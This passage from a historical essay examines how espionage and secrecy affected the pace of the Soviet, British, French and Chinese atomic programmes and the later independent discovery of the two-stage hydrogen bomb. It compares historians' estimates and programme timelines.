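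Plutonium's spontaneous fission was completely new to Soviet physicists, who had no plutonium to measure. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that they learned about it from Fuchs. The problem had ruled out a plutonium gun at Los Alamos, and because the Soviets knew about it, they could work on implosion from the day their weapons laboratory opened in the spring of 1946. Without Fuchs, they might have spent two years designing a plutonium gun.

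### The Smyth Report as a textbook

On 12 August 1945 the American government released Henry Smyth's official history of the Manhattan Project, which gave Soviet readers a good deal of information without espionage. It described isotope separation, reactors and plutonium production, but left out implosion. Groves had commissioned it to make clear what former employees could discuss and what they would be imprisoned for disclosing.

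Ord thinks the Smyth Report was of relatively little use to the Soviets, who already knew much of what it contained and valued it mainly as a check on unreliable spy reports. The historian Michael Gordin rates it higher in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), describing it as a guide to methods of separating isotopes, a checklist of the problems to solve, and a primer for the thousands of engineers and workers the state drafted into the project. Both can be right because they describe different readers. Kurchatov learned little from the report, but it was published, so it could reach the many people on the project to whom he could not show the stolen documents. For most of the people who built the plants, it was probably more useful than anything from Los Alamos.

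Soviet readers also learned from a deletion in the Smyth Report. Some fission products absorb neutrons and can shut down a reactor, and one of them had stopped the first large American reactor soon after it started in 1944. The report's first release contained a sentence about this "poisoning", which officials cut from the second release because they had meant to keep the problem secret. Within months the Soviets had compared the two versions sentence by sentence and noticed the change. As with the missing fission papers, the attempt to hide a fact showed that it mattered, and this time the fact itself was in the first version. The warning came almost three years before the Soviets' own plutonium reactor started, in time to allow for the problem in its design.

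### Estimates of the time saved

American officials made the first estimates soon after Fuchs confessed. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had advanced the Soviet bomb by one to two years. The only reasoning *GREAT HELP GIVEN RUSSIA BY BRITISH SPY* records is that only about 150 people in the United States, including Fuchs, knew how to make the bomb. That shows how much Fuchs could have told Moscow, but not how long Soviet scientists would have taken to work it out without him.

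The staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy gave a fuller argument in April 1951, concluding that Fuchs, Nunn May, Greenglass and Bruno Pontecorvo had together advanced the Soviet programme by "18 months as a minimum". They reasoned that if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviets had learned by the end of 1945, its own project would have been at least 18 months further on by 1951.

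This comparison has several weaknesses:

- The American project had plenty of uranium and money, so better information would have sped it up more than it could speed up the Soviet one.
- The staff gave great weight to Fuchs's knowledge of gaseous diffusion, which cannot have hastened the first Soviet bomb, because that bomb used plutonium.
- They had no proof that Pontecorvo, a physicist who had worked on the Canadian reactor, spied before he vanished behind the Iron Curtain in September 1950. Anything he took with him then arrived a year after the test.

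The committee also did not know about Theodore Hall, so it may have underestimated what Moscow received. Its figure concerns the whole Soviet atomic programme, not the date of the first bomb. The figure is more reasonable for the programme as a whole, since the diffusion data helped after the first bomb.

The same publication quotes William Laurence, the science reporter of the *New York Times*. He wrote that Fuchs's former colleagues at Los Alamos thought Fuchs had saved the Soviets at least a year. Laurence himself believed it was at least three years and possibly ten, but he gave no evidence.

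On the Soviet side, Georgy Flerov told a British film-maker in January 1989 that the spies had saved one or two years at most, according to the account Salon published. A few months later in Moscow, he said eighteen months or two years. He stressed that Soviet scientists still had to work everything out and make the explosives, reactors and plutonium at home. Flerov had worked on the bomb until the last minutes before the test, but he said he had never seen any of the intelligence and could not say which information had helped. He also thought the secret police were claiming too much of the credit, and he wanted the scientists to have it back. His concession of as much as two years is notable given that motive.

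Richard Rhodes, a historian of both the American and Soviet bombs, also estimates that espionage saved the Soviets two years. Ord reports that Rhodes bases this mainly on plutonium. Soviet spies revealed the plutonium route to a bomb in March 1943, and without them the Soviets would not have learned of it until August 1945. But the Soviets did not make full use of the extra time, because Kurchatov had few people and almost no uranium. He could start work on purer graphite and correct the Soviet view that a reactor would need enriched uranium, but he could not yet build one. The early information therefore probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by some months.

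In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway estimates that without espionage the first Soviet test would have come in 1951 or 1952, roughly one and a half to three years later than it did. He interviewed Khariton, Flerov and others, and he bases much of his case on the quality of Soviet physics before the war. In 1941, for example, Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich calculated, without any spy reports, that a bomb would need only 10 kilograms of uranium-235. They started from a paper that Peierls had published in Britain. (Peierls later recalled wondering whether he should have published it.) Scientists who could do that could probably have designed a bomb without espionage, but more slowly.

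Gordin is the most sceptical. He thinks espionage may have saved no time, though it removed a great deal of uncertainty. The best argument for his view is that a test needs both a design and plutonium, so it has to wait for whichever comes later. If Soviet scientists could have had their own design ready by the summer of 1949, when the plutonium arrived, then stealing one did not bring the test forward.

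Whether Soviet physicists could have designed the bomb in time without espionage depends on how quickly they would have found implosion. Los Alamos went from its opening to a test in 27 months. At the same rate, Khariton's laboratory would have had a design by the summer of 1948, a year before it was needed. At half the rate, it would have finished in the autumn of 1950. But it could have matched the American rate only if somebody had proposed implosion at the beginning and the laboratory had learned in good time that spontaneous fission would make a plutonium gun fail. Soviet plutonium became available in quantity only after June 1948, which might have delayed that discovery, although Flerov, a co-discoverer of spontaneous fission, would have known to look for it even in the tiny samples that the first reactor could make. After dropping the plutonium gun, Los Alamos needed about another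 year with some of the best physicists in the world, and Khariton had fewer specialists and less equipment.

Without espionage, it therefore seems more likely that Soviet designers would have had a design in 1950 or early 1951 than in the summer of 1949. Espionage probably saved them around one year, or perhaps a little more, which is towards the lower end of the usual range. Gordin's estimate of zero is possible, but only if the Soviet designers would have been about as fast as the Americans.

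### The Soviet design of 1951

The Soviet Union exploded its second bomb on 24 September 1951 and a third on 18 October, both of its own design. Weapons and Warfare describes a 1951 bomb that weighed half as much as the Nagasaki bomb and was about twice as powerful, at forty kilotons, with a core of both plutonium and uranium-235. The October bomb had the mixed core, which fits Holloway's statement that the first highly enriched uranium arrived that year. The weight is less certain than the other details. The Americans were not surprised this time. The CIA's *Soviet Atomic Energy Estimate* (1951), written the day before the October test, concluded that the September explosion gave no reason to revise its forecast of the Soviet programme.

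By September 1951, Soviet designers could make a better bomb than the one they had copied. If they could have done so without the stolen design, the theft advanced their first bomb by at most two years and one month. This would rule out Laurence's estimate of three to ten years and the later part of Holloway's range.

By 1951, however, the Soviet designers had studied the American bomb for years, built a copy and measured its explosion. Without that experience, they might have tested their own design later. But they might also have tested it sooner without the copy, because some of the people who might have finished the new design had spent the three years before the 1949 test on the copy, and once the copy worked, nobody needed the new design urgently. It is not obvious which effect is larger. Two years is still a reasonable upper estimate for the time espionage saved, though the 1951 test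 does not prove it.

### What secrecy could have bought without the theft

The time espionage saved the Soviet Union is the difference between when it built its bomb and when it would have built one without spies. This is usually shorter than the delay secrecy would have caused if nobody had stolen anything, which is the extra time needed to build a bomb without spies compared with building one after the Americans had published everything.

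A Soviet programme with an openly published design would probably have beaten the real one, if only slightly. Kurchatov could have handed the papers to every engineer, instead of feeding hints to a few colleagues, and nobody would have worried that they were disinformation. It would still have had to find uranium and make plutonium. Suppose that publication in August 1945 would have produced a Soviet bomb in February 1949, six months before the real test. The six months is only an assumption, but it shows how the quantities fit together:

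| Soviet bomb without spies | Time theft saved | Time secrecy would have bought without theft | Time secrecy bought in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1949 | None | 6 months | 6 months |
| August 1950 | 1 year | 1 year 6 months | 6 months |
| August 1951 | 2 years | 2 years 6 months | 6 months |
| August 1952 | 3 years | 3 years 6 months | 6 months |

In every case except the first, the spies therefore eliminated most of the delay that secrecy could have achieved. Even in the second and third rows, perfect security after 1945 would have delayed the Soviet bomb by only about eighteen months to two and a half years. It could not have delayed the bomb for the twenty years Groves predicted, because the explosion at Hiroshima had shown that the weapon worked and the Smyth Report had described most of the ways to make its fissile material.

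Stronger security would also have had to protect the right information to delay the Soviet bomb of 1949. Concealing implosion and the trouble with plutonium might have delayed it by a year or more, but concealing gaseous diffusion would not have delayed it. The Smyth Report disclosed neither implosion nor the trouble with plutonium, so American officials chose sensibly which technical facts to withhold in August 1945, but Fuchs and Hall had already passed on the most important of them.

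## 1946 to 1964: Britain, France and China build their own bombs

British scientists had worked inside the American project and helped to develop the secrets that American officials guarded after 1945. A few French scientists had worked with British scientists in Canada. China had no part in the wartime work, but the Soviet Union later helped it for several years and then stopped. Each country therefore had some of another country's knowledge and had to work out the rest itself.

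### Britain and the McMahon Act

In 1941 the British bomb project was larger than the American one and further ahead. It soon fell behind, and in July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset". He wanted to use it to negotiate a merger while the Americans still needed it. Churchill and Roosevelt met at Quebec in August 1943 and agreed to merge the projects. About two dozen scientists from Britain went to Los Alamos, and others worked on enrichment in New York and Berkeley or on reactors in Montreal.

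British scientists helped the American bomb project. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the early American work on implosion was too formal and mathematical. Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on fluid motion, supplied most of the simple physical intuition it lacked.

In September 1944 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war. Their agreement did not bind later presidents, and the Americans could not find their copy because somebody had filed it among naval papers, apparently thinking that "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the bomb project, had something to do with ships' guns. In April 1946 Truman told Clement Attlee, the new prime minister, that he did not consider the United States obliged to help Britain build an atomic plant.

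Congress then made most help illegal. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it, on 1 August 1946, and it took effect at the start of 1947. FAS describes it as the first American statute to set up a programme for restricting information. It created a category called "Restricted Data", which covered civilian as well as military atomic information. Brown notes that passing such data to others could carry the death penalty. The original bill had offered some exchange with foreign scientists, but Alan Nunn May's arrest for spying in February 1946, while Congress was debating the bill, helped make it stricter. The Act made no exception for Britain, and British scientists still in America lost access to papers they had written a few days earlier.

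British ministers approved a plutonium reactor in December 1945 but did not formally decide to make a bomb until 8 January 1947. Attlee feared that the United States might withdraw from Europe again. William Penney, a mathematician who had worked at Los Alamos and watched the bombing of Nagasaki from an aircraft, was to lead the design work but was not told until May.

### What the British knew and where the time went

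The scientists who came back from Los Alamos understood the plutonium bomb well, and Penney decided to copy it closely. James Chadwick, who had led the British mission, also kept a complete set of lectures that a younger colleague, A. P. French, had written up by June 1947. The Montreal team brought home a design for an experimental reactor and a method of extracting plutonium that wasted less uranium than the American one.

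Britain had no experience of making plutonium in quantity, because the Americans had kept British scientists away from the reactors at Hanford. British engineers had to work out for themselves how to build large reactors and how to purify and shape the metal. They also had to set up factories for uranium and for the bomb's precisely made explosives. Penney first thought he would need 220 staff, but by mid-1948 he needed nearly 500.

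Penney underestimated how many people he would need even though he had seen Los Alamos at full size, and bomb designers everywhere seem to have made the same mistake. MacKenzie reports that in 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. When Yuli Khariton asked for 70 people to design the Soviet bomb, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number.

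Most of Britain's time went on plutonium:

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a type of reactor and a site | December 1945 to September 1947 | 1 year 9 months |
| Building the first reactor at Windscale | September 1947 to October 1950 | 3 years 1 month |
| Making and purifying plutonium for one bomb | October 1950 to August 1952 | 1 year 10 months |
| Final assembly and test | August to October 1952 | 2 months |

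The first stage took so long partly because the British knew a little about Hanford but not enough. The American reactors used water for cooling, and a sudden loss of water could make them overheat. The Americans had built theirs in a remote place, but the only comparable sites in Britain were in northern and western Scotland. In 1946 Lord Portal, who ran the British programme, heard that neutron damage to the graphite had nearly shut down the Hanford reactors. Groves advised him not to build a reactor at all. By April 1947 the engineers had persuaded Portal to use gas cooling instead. They would have preferred helium, but it came mainly from the United States, which, under the McMahon Act, would not supply it for weapons work, so they used air.

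Under a limited exchange agreement, the American reactor expert Walter Zinn came to Britain in 1948 with crucial information on graphite damage. The British were already machining the graphite blocks and had to change the layout. Because of mistakes in their own calculations, the finished reactors produced less plutonium than planned. The chemists cast their first piece of plutonium on 31 March 1952, but it was too impure for a bomb. Penney's group met its August deadline only because the plants took emergency measures and an improved design needed 15 per cent less plutonium. Britain exploded the bomb aboard a frigate off the Monte Bello Islands, Australia, on 3 October 1952.

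Britain was also short of money. Between January 1946 and March 1953 it spent £44 million building nuclear weapons facilities, or about $120 million to $180 million at the exchange rates of the time. By the figures Ord cites, the United States spent $1.8 billion in the last three years of its wartime project. The comparison is rough because the American figure includes running costs and two complete routes to a bomb, but these differences are too small to explain the gap.

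Britain might have had American bombs earlier. After the Soviet test of 1949, the United States offered Britain some if it gave up its own programme. The British refused to depend on another country, but suggested that they could stop production if the Americans stored bombs in Britain under British control. Several powerful Americans opposed the idea, and the arrest of Klaus Fuchs in February 1950 ended the discussions.

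Before the British test, Congress relaxed the law slightly. *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed the United States to share certain restricted data with other nations, subject to conditions and a decision by the president. It did not cover weapon designs, and both Windscale reactors were already running by October 1951.

### France

French scientists had been close to the wartime project but had never worked at Los Alamos. In June 1940 Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski escaped to Britain with France's stock of heavy water, and later moved to the Montreal laboratory. Kowarski led the construction of a small heavy-water reactor in Canada. In September 1945 it became the first reactor to run outside the United States. The chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt had worked in Chicago in 1942 with Glenn Seaborg's group, which was learning how to extract plutonium, and he continued this work in Montreal.

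France's future government learned of the coming bomb more than a year before Hiroshima. When General de Gaulle visited Ottawa in July 1944, Goldschmidt, Jules Guéron and Pierre Auger told him about it without permission during a few minutes alone with him.

When these scientists went home after the war, they could not take documents, but by Goldschmidt's later account the British accepted that they would use their knowledge discreetly in France. So the French began with experience of small reactors and plutonium chemistry, but none of them had helped design a bomb.

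De Gaulle founded an atomic energy commission in October 1945, with Frédéric Joliot-Curie as its scientific head. It had little money and no access to the Congolese uranium that Britain and America had bought up. But Kowarski's team started a reactor near Paris in December 1948, using uranium that the French had kept from before the war, and Goldschmidt's chemists extracted a tiny amount of plutonium the following year. Ord remarks that uranium is too common in low-grade ores for anybody to control it for long, and French prospectors found better ore than that in the Limousin, in central France, within three years of the commission's founding.

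For nearly a decade no French government decided to build a bomb. Joliot-Curie, a communist, wanted only peaceful work, and the government dismissed him in 1950 over his politics. In July 1952 parliament approved a five-year plan for plutonium reactors at Marcoule, on the Rhône. Officially this was an energy programme, though some of its supporters knew that plutonium could also be used in bombs.

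The political decision to build a French bomb is hard to date. Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France held a meeting about the bomb on 26 December 1954, and most histories treat this as the start of the weapons programme. He later denied that he had decided anything, and his government fell six weeks after the meeting. Officials kept the work going with money from the defence budget. Support for the programme grew after the Suez crisis of 1956, in which American pressure forced Britain and France to abandon an invasion of Egypt. In April 1958 Prime Minister Félix Gaillard ordered preparations for a test in early 1960, and de Gaulle kept that date when he returned to power in June.

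France tested its bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960, with a yield of about 70 kilotons, more than three times that of the Nagasaki bomb. Its designers had no American drawings and no one who had seen any, but they had fifteen years of published physics, including the papers that governments released at a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955. There the French published their method of extracting plutonium, which the Americans and British had been keeping secret.

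### China

Mao Zedong and other Chinese leaders decided on a nuclear programme at a meeting on 15 January 1955. China had few nuclear scientists, but some of the best had trained abroad, in physics but not in bomb design. Qian Sanqiang, who organised much of the research, had worked with the Joliot-Curies in Paris, and Deng Jiaxian, who led the theoretical work on the bomb, had earned his doctorate in Indiana in 1950.

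The Soviet Union agreed in 1955 to help China with uranium prospecting and basic research, and in 1956 with building a nuclear industry. On 15 October 1957 it promised a sample atomic bomb and the technical data for making one. Khrushchev wanted Chinese political support that year, but relations soon deteriorated. In a letter of 20 June 1959 Moscow refused to send the bomb or the data, citing its talks with the West on banning nuclear tests. In July 1960 it announced that it was recalling its experts from every part of the Chinese economy. More than 200 of them worked in the nuclear industry. They had gone by the end of August, taking many of their drawings with them.

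| Part of the programme | Delivered before the break | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An experimental reactor and a cyclotron near Beijing; training in the Soviet Union | Little |
| Uranium | Help with prospecting; designs for mines and mills | A working supply of the uranium gas needed for enrichment |
| Enrichment | Most of the main machinery for a gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou | Some auxiliary equipment, replacement membranes and the skill to run the plant |
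| Plutonium | Preliminary designs and the start of construction for a reactor in Gansu | Most of the reactor's equipment and the chemical plant |
| Bomb | Lectures by three Soviet weapon designers in Beijing in 1958 | The sample bomb and its drawings |

China's leaders put off the plutonium reactor and concentrated on the enrichment plant at Lanzhou, because most of the machinery for it had already arrived. The first Chinese bomb therefore used enriched uranium, unlike the first bombs tested by the other four countries.

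The Soviet lectures of 1958 gave the Chinese an outline to follow, but they also included a wrong number, which occupied some of China's best people for about a year because they respected the source. Deng's group had notes of the lectures and found that this important figure did not fit its own calculations. The lecturers had gone home, so the group could not ask them. It repeated the work nine times, mostly with hand-operated calculators, and kept getting a different answer from the Soviet one. In 1961 the physicist Zhou Guangzhao produced a theoretical argument that the Soviet figure could not be right.

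The break also came during the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, and in 1961 some leaders wanted to slow the programme down or stop it. The leadership decided to continue, and in November 1962 a commission under the premier, Zhou Enlai, took charge with authority over every ministry involved. Lanzhou produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964. China tested its first bomb on 16 October, under the code name 596, after the year and month of the Soviet letter.

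### The five programmes compared

| Country | Firm decision to first test | Inherited knowledge | Foreign help | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | September 1942 to July 1945: 2 years 10 months | Published physics; the British Maud report | British scientists; Congolese and Canadian uranium | Fissile material, then implosion |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 to August 1949: 4 years | Stolen design; the Smyth Report | German specialists and uranium | Uranium, then plutonium |
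| Britain | January 1947 to October 1952: 5 years 9 months | Experience at Los Alamos and Montreal | Congolese uranium; limited American information from 1948 | Plutonium |
| France | December 1954 to February 1960: 5 years 2 months | Experience in Canada; growing open literature | Very little | Political decision, then plutonium |
| China | January 1955 to October 1964: 9 years 9 months | Soviet lectures; open literature | Soviet plant, designs and training until 1960 | Enriched uranium |

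MacKenzie's chronology uses almost the same starting years. They are reasonable, but other dates are too, and the choice changes the order of the countries:

| Country | An early start | Time to first test | A late start | Time to first test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | October 1941: Roosevelt backs research on a bomb | 3 years 9 months | September 1942: the project gets top priority | 2 years 10 months |
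| Soviet Union | September 1942: order to resume uranium research | 6 years 11 months | August 1945: Stalin's decree | 4 years |
| Britain | August 1941: Churchill backs the Maud proposal | 11 years 1 month | January 1947: formal decision | 5 years 9 months |
| France | October 1945: atomic energy commission founded | 14 years 4 months | April 1958: order to prepare a test | 1 year 10 months |
| China | January 1955: Mao's decision | 9 years 9 months | June 1959: Moscow refuses the sample bomb | 5 years 4 months |

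France ranks slowest when the count starts from an early date and fastest when it starts from a late one. The 22 months counted from April 1958 leave out much of the work. By then one reactor at Marcoule had been running for two years, and the weapon designers had been at work for about three. Any country that builds its plutonium reactors under a civil label and decides on the bomb afterwards will look quick if the count starts from the decision.

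A better comparison starts when each government approved the reactors that made the plutonium. Britain took 6 years 10 months from then to its first test, starting in December 1945, and France took 7 years 7 months, starting in July 1952. The countries look much more alike on this basis, even though Britain had people who had worked on the original bomb and France did not.

It also helps to split each country's time to reproduction, counted from the American test of July 1945, at the firm decision:

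| Country | Before the decision | After the decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1 month | 4 years | 4 years 1 month |
| Britain | 1 year 6 months | 5 years 9 months | 7 years 3 months |
| France | 9 years 5 months | 5 years 2 months | 14 years 7 months |
| China | 9 years 6 months | 9 years 9 months | 19 years 3 months |

American secrecy can have done little to delay France and China in the years before each decided to build a bomb. French governments in those years did not want a bomb or could not agree on one, and China was fighting a civil war and then a war in Korea. The totals of fourteen years for France and nineteen for China therefore greatly overstate how long the secret held.

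### Did secrecy or resources set the pace?

Secrecy did delay Britain's bomb. With full access to Hanford's drawings and engineers, Britain could probably have avoided much of the 21 months it spent choosing a reactor and a site, and some of its trouble producing enough plutonium. But getting plutonium two years earlier would have advanced the test by two years only if Penney had also worked faster, because his explosive parts arrived only in 1952 and his plutonium building was not ready until that April. American weapon drawings would have helped him do that, so one to two years seems a fair estimate of the delay the McMahon Act caused. Some of that delay came from withheld goods, such as helium, rather than withheld information.

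Secrecy probably delayed France less. It caused no delay while no French government wanted a bomb, and by the time one did, much of the reactor physics and chemistry was public. French designers still had to invent a weapon without help, but they did so while the plutonium was being produced at Marcoule.

China is harder to judge because the Soviet withdrawal took away instructors, equipment and information all at once. Lanzhou's main machinery was largely in place when the Soviet experts left, yet the plant did not produce weapons-grade uranium for another three and a half years. With Soviet help it might have done so a year or two sooner. A sample bomb alone would not have brought the test forward much, since the Chinese had no weapons-grade uranium to put in a copy until January 1964.

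The comparison between Britain and the Soviet Union suggests that money, material and political will mattered more than knowledge. Both countries set out to copy the same American bomb. Britain had scientists who had helped to build it and a share of the best uranium ore in the world, while the Soviets had documents and poor ore. If knowledge had been the main constraint, Britain should have finished much faster. The Soviet Union took less time because Stalin spared neither workers nor money.

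Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, draw a different conclusion from these two cases. Both countries took longer to copy the bomb than the Americans had taken to invent it, and the British copy differed significantly from the original. They take this as evidence that the bomb depended on tacit knowledge, which each country had to create again. They are right that drawings could not solve many of the practical problems. But the time each country took is weak evidence, because most of the delay in both came from producing fissile material with fewer resources. Tacit knowledge also passes most easily between people who work together, so if it were the main obstacle, Britain, which had people who had worked with the Americans, should have been the quicker of the two.

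MacKenzie also gives evidence against the importance of inherited experience. As far as he could establish, the first test of every foreign programme succeeded, including those with no personal contact with an earlier one. The Livermore laboratory in California, which opened in 1952 with access to Los Alamos documents, failed in its first two tests. The first explosion was so weak that it left the tower standing. Livermore had deliberately tried something new, while the foreign programmes were mostly trying to make something that worked. A cautious design seems to have mattered more than inherited experience.

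In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists what a state needs besides the will to build a bomb, including fissile material, several kinds of specialist, processing plants, money, a test site, and institutions able to manage a very large construction project. Classification can make some of these more expensive, mainly by forcing a country to repeat experiments and build the wrong thing first, but it cannot withhold most of them.

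The McMahon Act delayed Britain more than it delayed the Soviet Union, which already had the design of the plutonium bomb when Congress passed the act. The Defense Science Board (1970), a panel that advised the Pentagon, later observed that secrecy is likely to work far better against "restrained friends" than against a determined adversary. Britain, one such friend, obeyed the rules, repeatedly asked for information it believed the United States had promised, and spent several years working out things the Americans already knew.

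The British, French and Chinese programmes cannot establish how long a country would have taken to build the bomb entirely by its own work. All three had the example of Hiroshima and the Smyth Report. Britain also had veterans of Los Alamos, France had Goldschmidt's chemistry, and China had Soviet machines. The French weapon design comes closest to independent discovery, because its designers had no secret drawings and no colleague who had built a bomb. But they knew from the start that plutonium would work and that the Americans had needed less than three years.

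## 1951 to 1968: five countries reach the hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb is a better test of independent discovery than the first Soviet fission bomb, whose designers had stolen plans. In the spring of 1951, two American scientists found the idea that made the hydrogen bomb practical. This was more than a year after the arrest of Klaus Fuchs and almost five years after he left Los Alamos. Nobody has identified a spy who could have passed the idea on, yet four other countries had reached it by 1968.

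The physicist Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam devised a two-stage design. A fission bomb explodes first, and its radiation squeezes a separate charge of fusion fuel to a very high density. The fuel then releases far more energy than the fission bomb could alone.

Since 1942 Teller had favoured a different scheme, the Classical Super, in which a fission bomb would heat one part of the fuel and the reaction would spread through the rest. President Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb in January 1950, when nobody knew how to make one. Within months Ulam and others had calculated that the Classical Super would need enormous amounts of a rare fuel to start, and that the reaction would probably die out anyway.

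### Dates and gaps

| Country | Two-stage idea | First full test | Idea to test | Test after the American one | Test after own first fission bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | March 1951 | November 1952 | 1 year 8 months | – | 7 years 4 months |
| Soviet Union | January 1954 | November 1955 | 1 year 10 months | 3 years | 6 years 3 months |
| Britain | About late 1955 | November 1957 | About 2 years | 5 years | 5 years 1 month |
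| China | Late 1965 | June 1967 | About 1 year 8 months | 14 years 7 months | 2 years 8 months |
| France | April 1967 | August 1968 | 1 year 4 months | 15 years 9 months | 8 years 6 months |

The test dates are firm, but the dates of the ideas are less certain. The Soviet date is that of the earliest surviving record, a short memo by Yakov Zeldovich and Andrei Sakharov that Wellerstein and Geist (2017) discuss in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*. *The Soviet Response*, a page on the Atomic Archive website, dates the use of radiation slightly later, after an American test in March 1954. Both can be right, because the Soviet designers seem to have first planned to use the fission bomb's shock wave rather than its radiation. The Chinese and French dates come from participants' later accounts.

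The Soviet gap also depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. In August 1953, nine months after the first American test, the Soviet Union tested a single-stage bomb called the Sloika, or "layer cake", which got about a fifth of its energy from fusion. It was 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb and small enough for an aircraft to carry, while the American device, Mike, needed about 80 tons of cooling equipment. American physicists did not count the Sloika because designers could not scale it up indefinitely. Wellerstein and Geist think politics also encouraged them to play it down, since a Soviet lead would have helped those who accused J. Robert Oppenheimer of delaying the American programme.

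All five countries carried out their first full test between sixteen months and about two years after having the idea. Each already had fission bombs, people who knew how to test them and most of the factories it needed. The speed of the fission programmes had depended mainly on making fissile material, but with the hydrogen bomb the countries differed mainly in how long they took to have the idea. A government could therefore hope to gain more time by keeping this idea secret than it had by hiding the design of the fission bomb.

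### What Fuchs could have told Moscow

Fuchs knew a lot about the Classical Super. In April 1946 he attended a secret conference on it at Los Alamos, and that spring he and the mathematician John von Neumann applied for a secret patent on a way to start the reaction. Their scheme used radiation from a fission bomb to help compress a small amount of fuel, which was one part of the 1951 idea.

Vladimir Barkovsky, a former Soviet intelligence officer, told a conference in 1996 that he had collected the papers from Fuchs in London on 13 March 1948 (De Geer, *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, 2018). The patent had therefore stayed secret for a little under two years.

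In 1952, American physicists began to argue about how much Fuchs's information mattered. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, wrote that the successful designs were almost the opposite of those of 1946. He thought the Russians had wasted their effort if they had followed Fuchs's information. Teller replied that his own invention was "a relatively slight modification" of ideas generally known in 1946. Bethe considered it a stroke of genius, and partly an accident. In a memorandum that Hirsch and Mathews (1990) obtained for *The H-Bomb*, he wrote that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviet project had taken a similar course.

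The Soviet project did take a similar course, less than two years after Bethe wrote this. Either he had overestimated how hard the idea was to find, or the Soviets had help.

Soviet records suggest that the patent gave Soviet physicists little technical help. Officials who reviewed Fuchs's material in 1948 noted some new points about radiation, but Zeldovich's group, which was working on a Soviet version of the Classical Super, did not develop them. A second group, under Igor Tamm, included Sakharov, who invented the Sloika in 1948. He might have seen more in the patent, because compression was central to his design. In March 1949 Yuli Khariton asked permission to show Tamm the intelligence, but Lavrenti Beria refused in order to limit how many people knew about it. Gorelik (2020), in *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*, argues that Sakharov was by then better prepared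 than Teller to understand Fuchs's idea.

That is possible, but the American experience counts against it. Los Alamos had the same patent in its files, yet nobody there arrived at the two-stage design for five years. The difficult step was giving up the Classical Super, which the patent was meant to make work.

Fuchs's material also persuaded the Soviet leadership that the Americans were serious about the hydrogen bomb, and a much larger Soviet effort began in June 1948. That impression was misleading, since the United States made little progress before 1949. The material also kept Zeldovich's group working on the Classical Super, a design that did not work. American scientists found this out in 1950, but according to Gorelik the Soviets did not until the end of 1953. The design's failure was therefore a valuable secret, and it held for more than three years. Fuchs could not have revealed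 it, because he had left before anyone knew.

Information may also have travelled from the Soviet Union to the United States. Arnold Kramish, who had worked on intelligence for the Atomic Energy Commission, told De Geer that shortly before the breakthrough he had given Ulam a report on Soviet attempts to compress fusion fuel with magnetic fields. Kramish believed that the report prompted Ulam's idea. This is weak evidence, because De Geer is recounting conversations from the 1990s, but if Kramish was right, the idea was not wholly independent even in the United States.

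### The document lost on a train

In January 1953 the United States lost a much better guide to the hydrogen bomb than anything Fuchs had known. Staff of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had written a history of the programme to show that Oppenheimer and the Atomic Energy Commission had neglected it. They asked John Wheeler, a physicist who ran a hydrogen bomb project at Princeton, to check six pages. The history was Top Secret, but they marked the extract only Secret, which let them send it by registered mail instead of with an armed guard.

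Wheeler took the pages on an overnight train to Washington and read them in his berth. Wellerstein (2019), in *John Wheeler’s H-bomb blues*, reconstructs the next morning from FBI files. Wheeler left the envelope in a lavatory stall, climbed on the washstand to watch the next occupant through a grille, and rushed in to recover it when the man came out. Half an hour later he opened the envelope and found the document missing. The FBI had the carriage taken apart and tried to trace the other passengers, but its own experts could not read the handwriting in the passenger list. Its agents thought the pages had most likely been thrown out with the rubbish.

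A rival could have learned from the six pages nearly everything important about which approach worked, including how the Americans had moved away from the Classical Super. A Soviet physicist who read them could have avoided years of mistakes.

There is no sign that a Soviet agent stole the document. A thief would have had to take one classified document from the envelope and leave another behind. Since the end of the Cold War, Russian intelligence veterans have boasted about other atomic successes but have not claimed this one, although it would have let them take credit from Sakharov, who became a prominent dissident. The Soviet programme also did not change course in early 1953. It kept working on the Classical Super for most of that year and first recorded the two-stage idea a year after Wheeler's journey.

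### What fallout could reveal

The Mike test on 1 November 1952 scattered debris around the world, where any government could collect it. Hirsch and Mathews argued in 1990 that this debris may have given the secret away. They relied mainly on interviews with Bethe, who said that a competent analyst could tell from the mixture of heavy elements in the debris that the fuel had burned under strong compression, which he called the "key to the whole business". The debris also contained two previously unknown elements, and American scientists published papers about them.

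According to History News Network's *A Hydrogen Bomb by Any Other Name*, analysts can tell from a bomb's debris whether fusion took place, whether the fissile material was uranium or plutonium, and even whether fission and fusion began in different places. In September 1953 a panel under Bethe worked out from the Sloika's debris that it was a single-stage bomb using uranium. But the panel already knew about two-stage bombs and could check the debris against that idea, while Soviet analysts would have had to infer the idea without being told of it.

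De Geer (1991), in *The radioactive signature of the hydrogen bomb*, argued that an analyst would have needed another clue in addition to the signs Hirsch and Mathews described. He illustrated this clue with data from a Chinese test in 1976.

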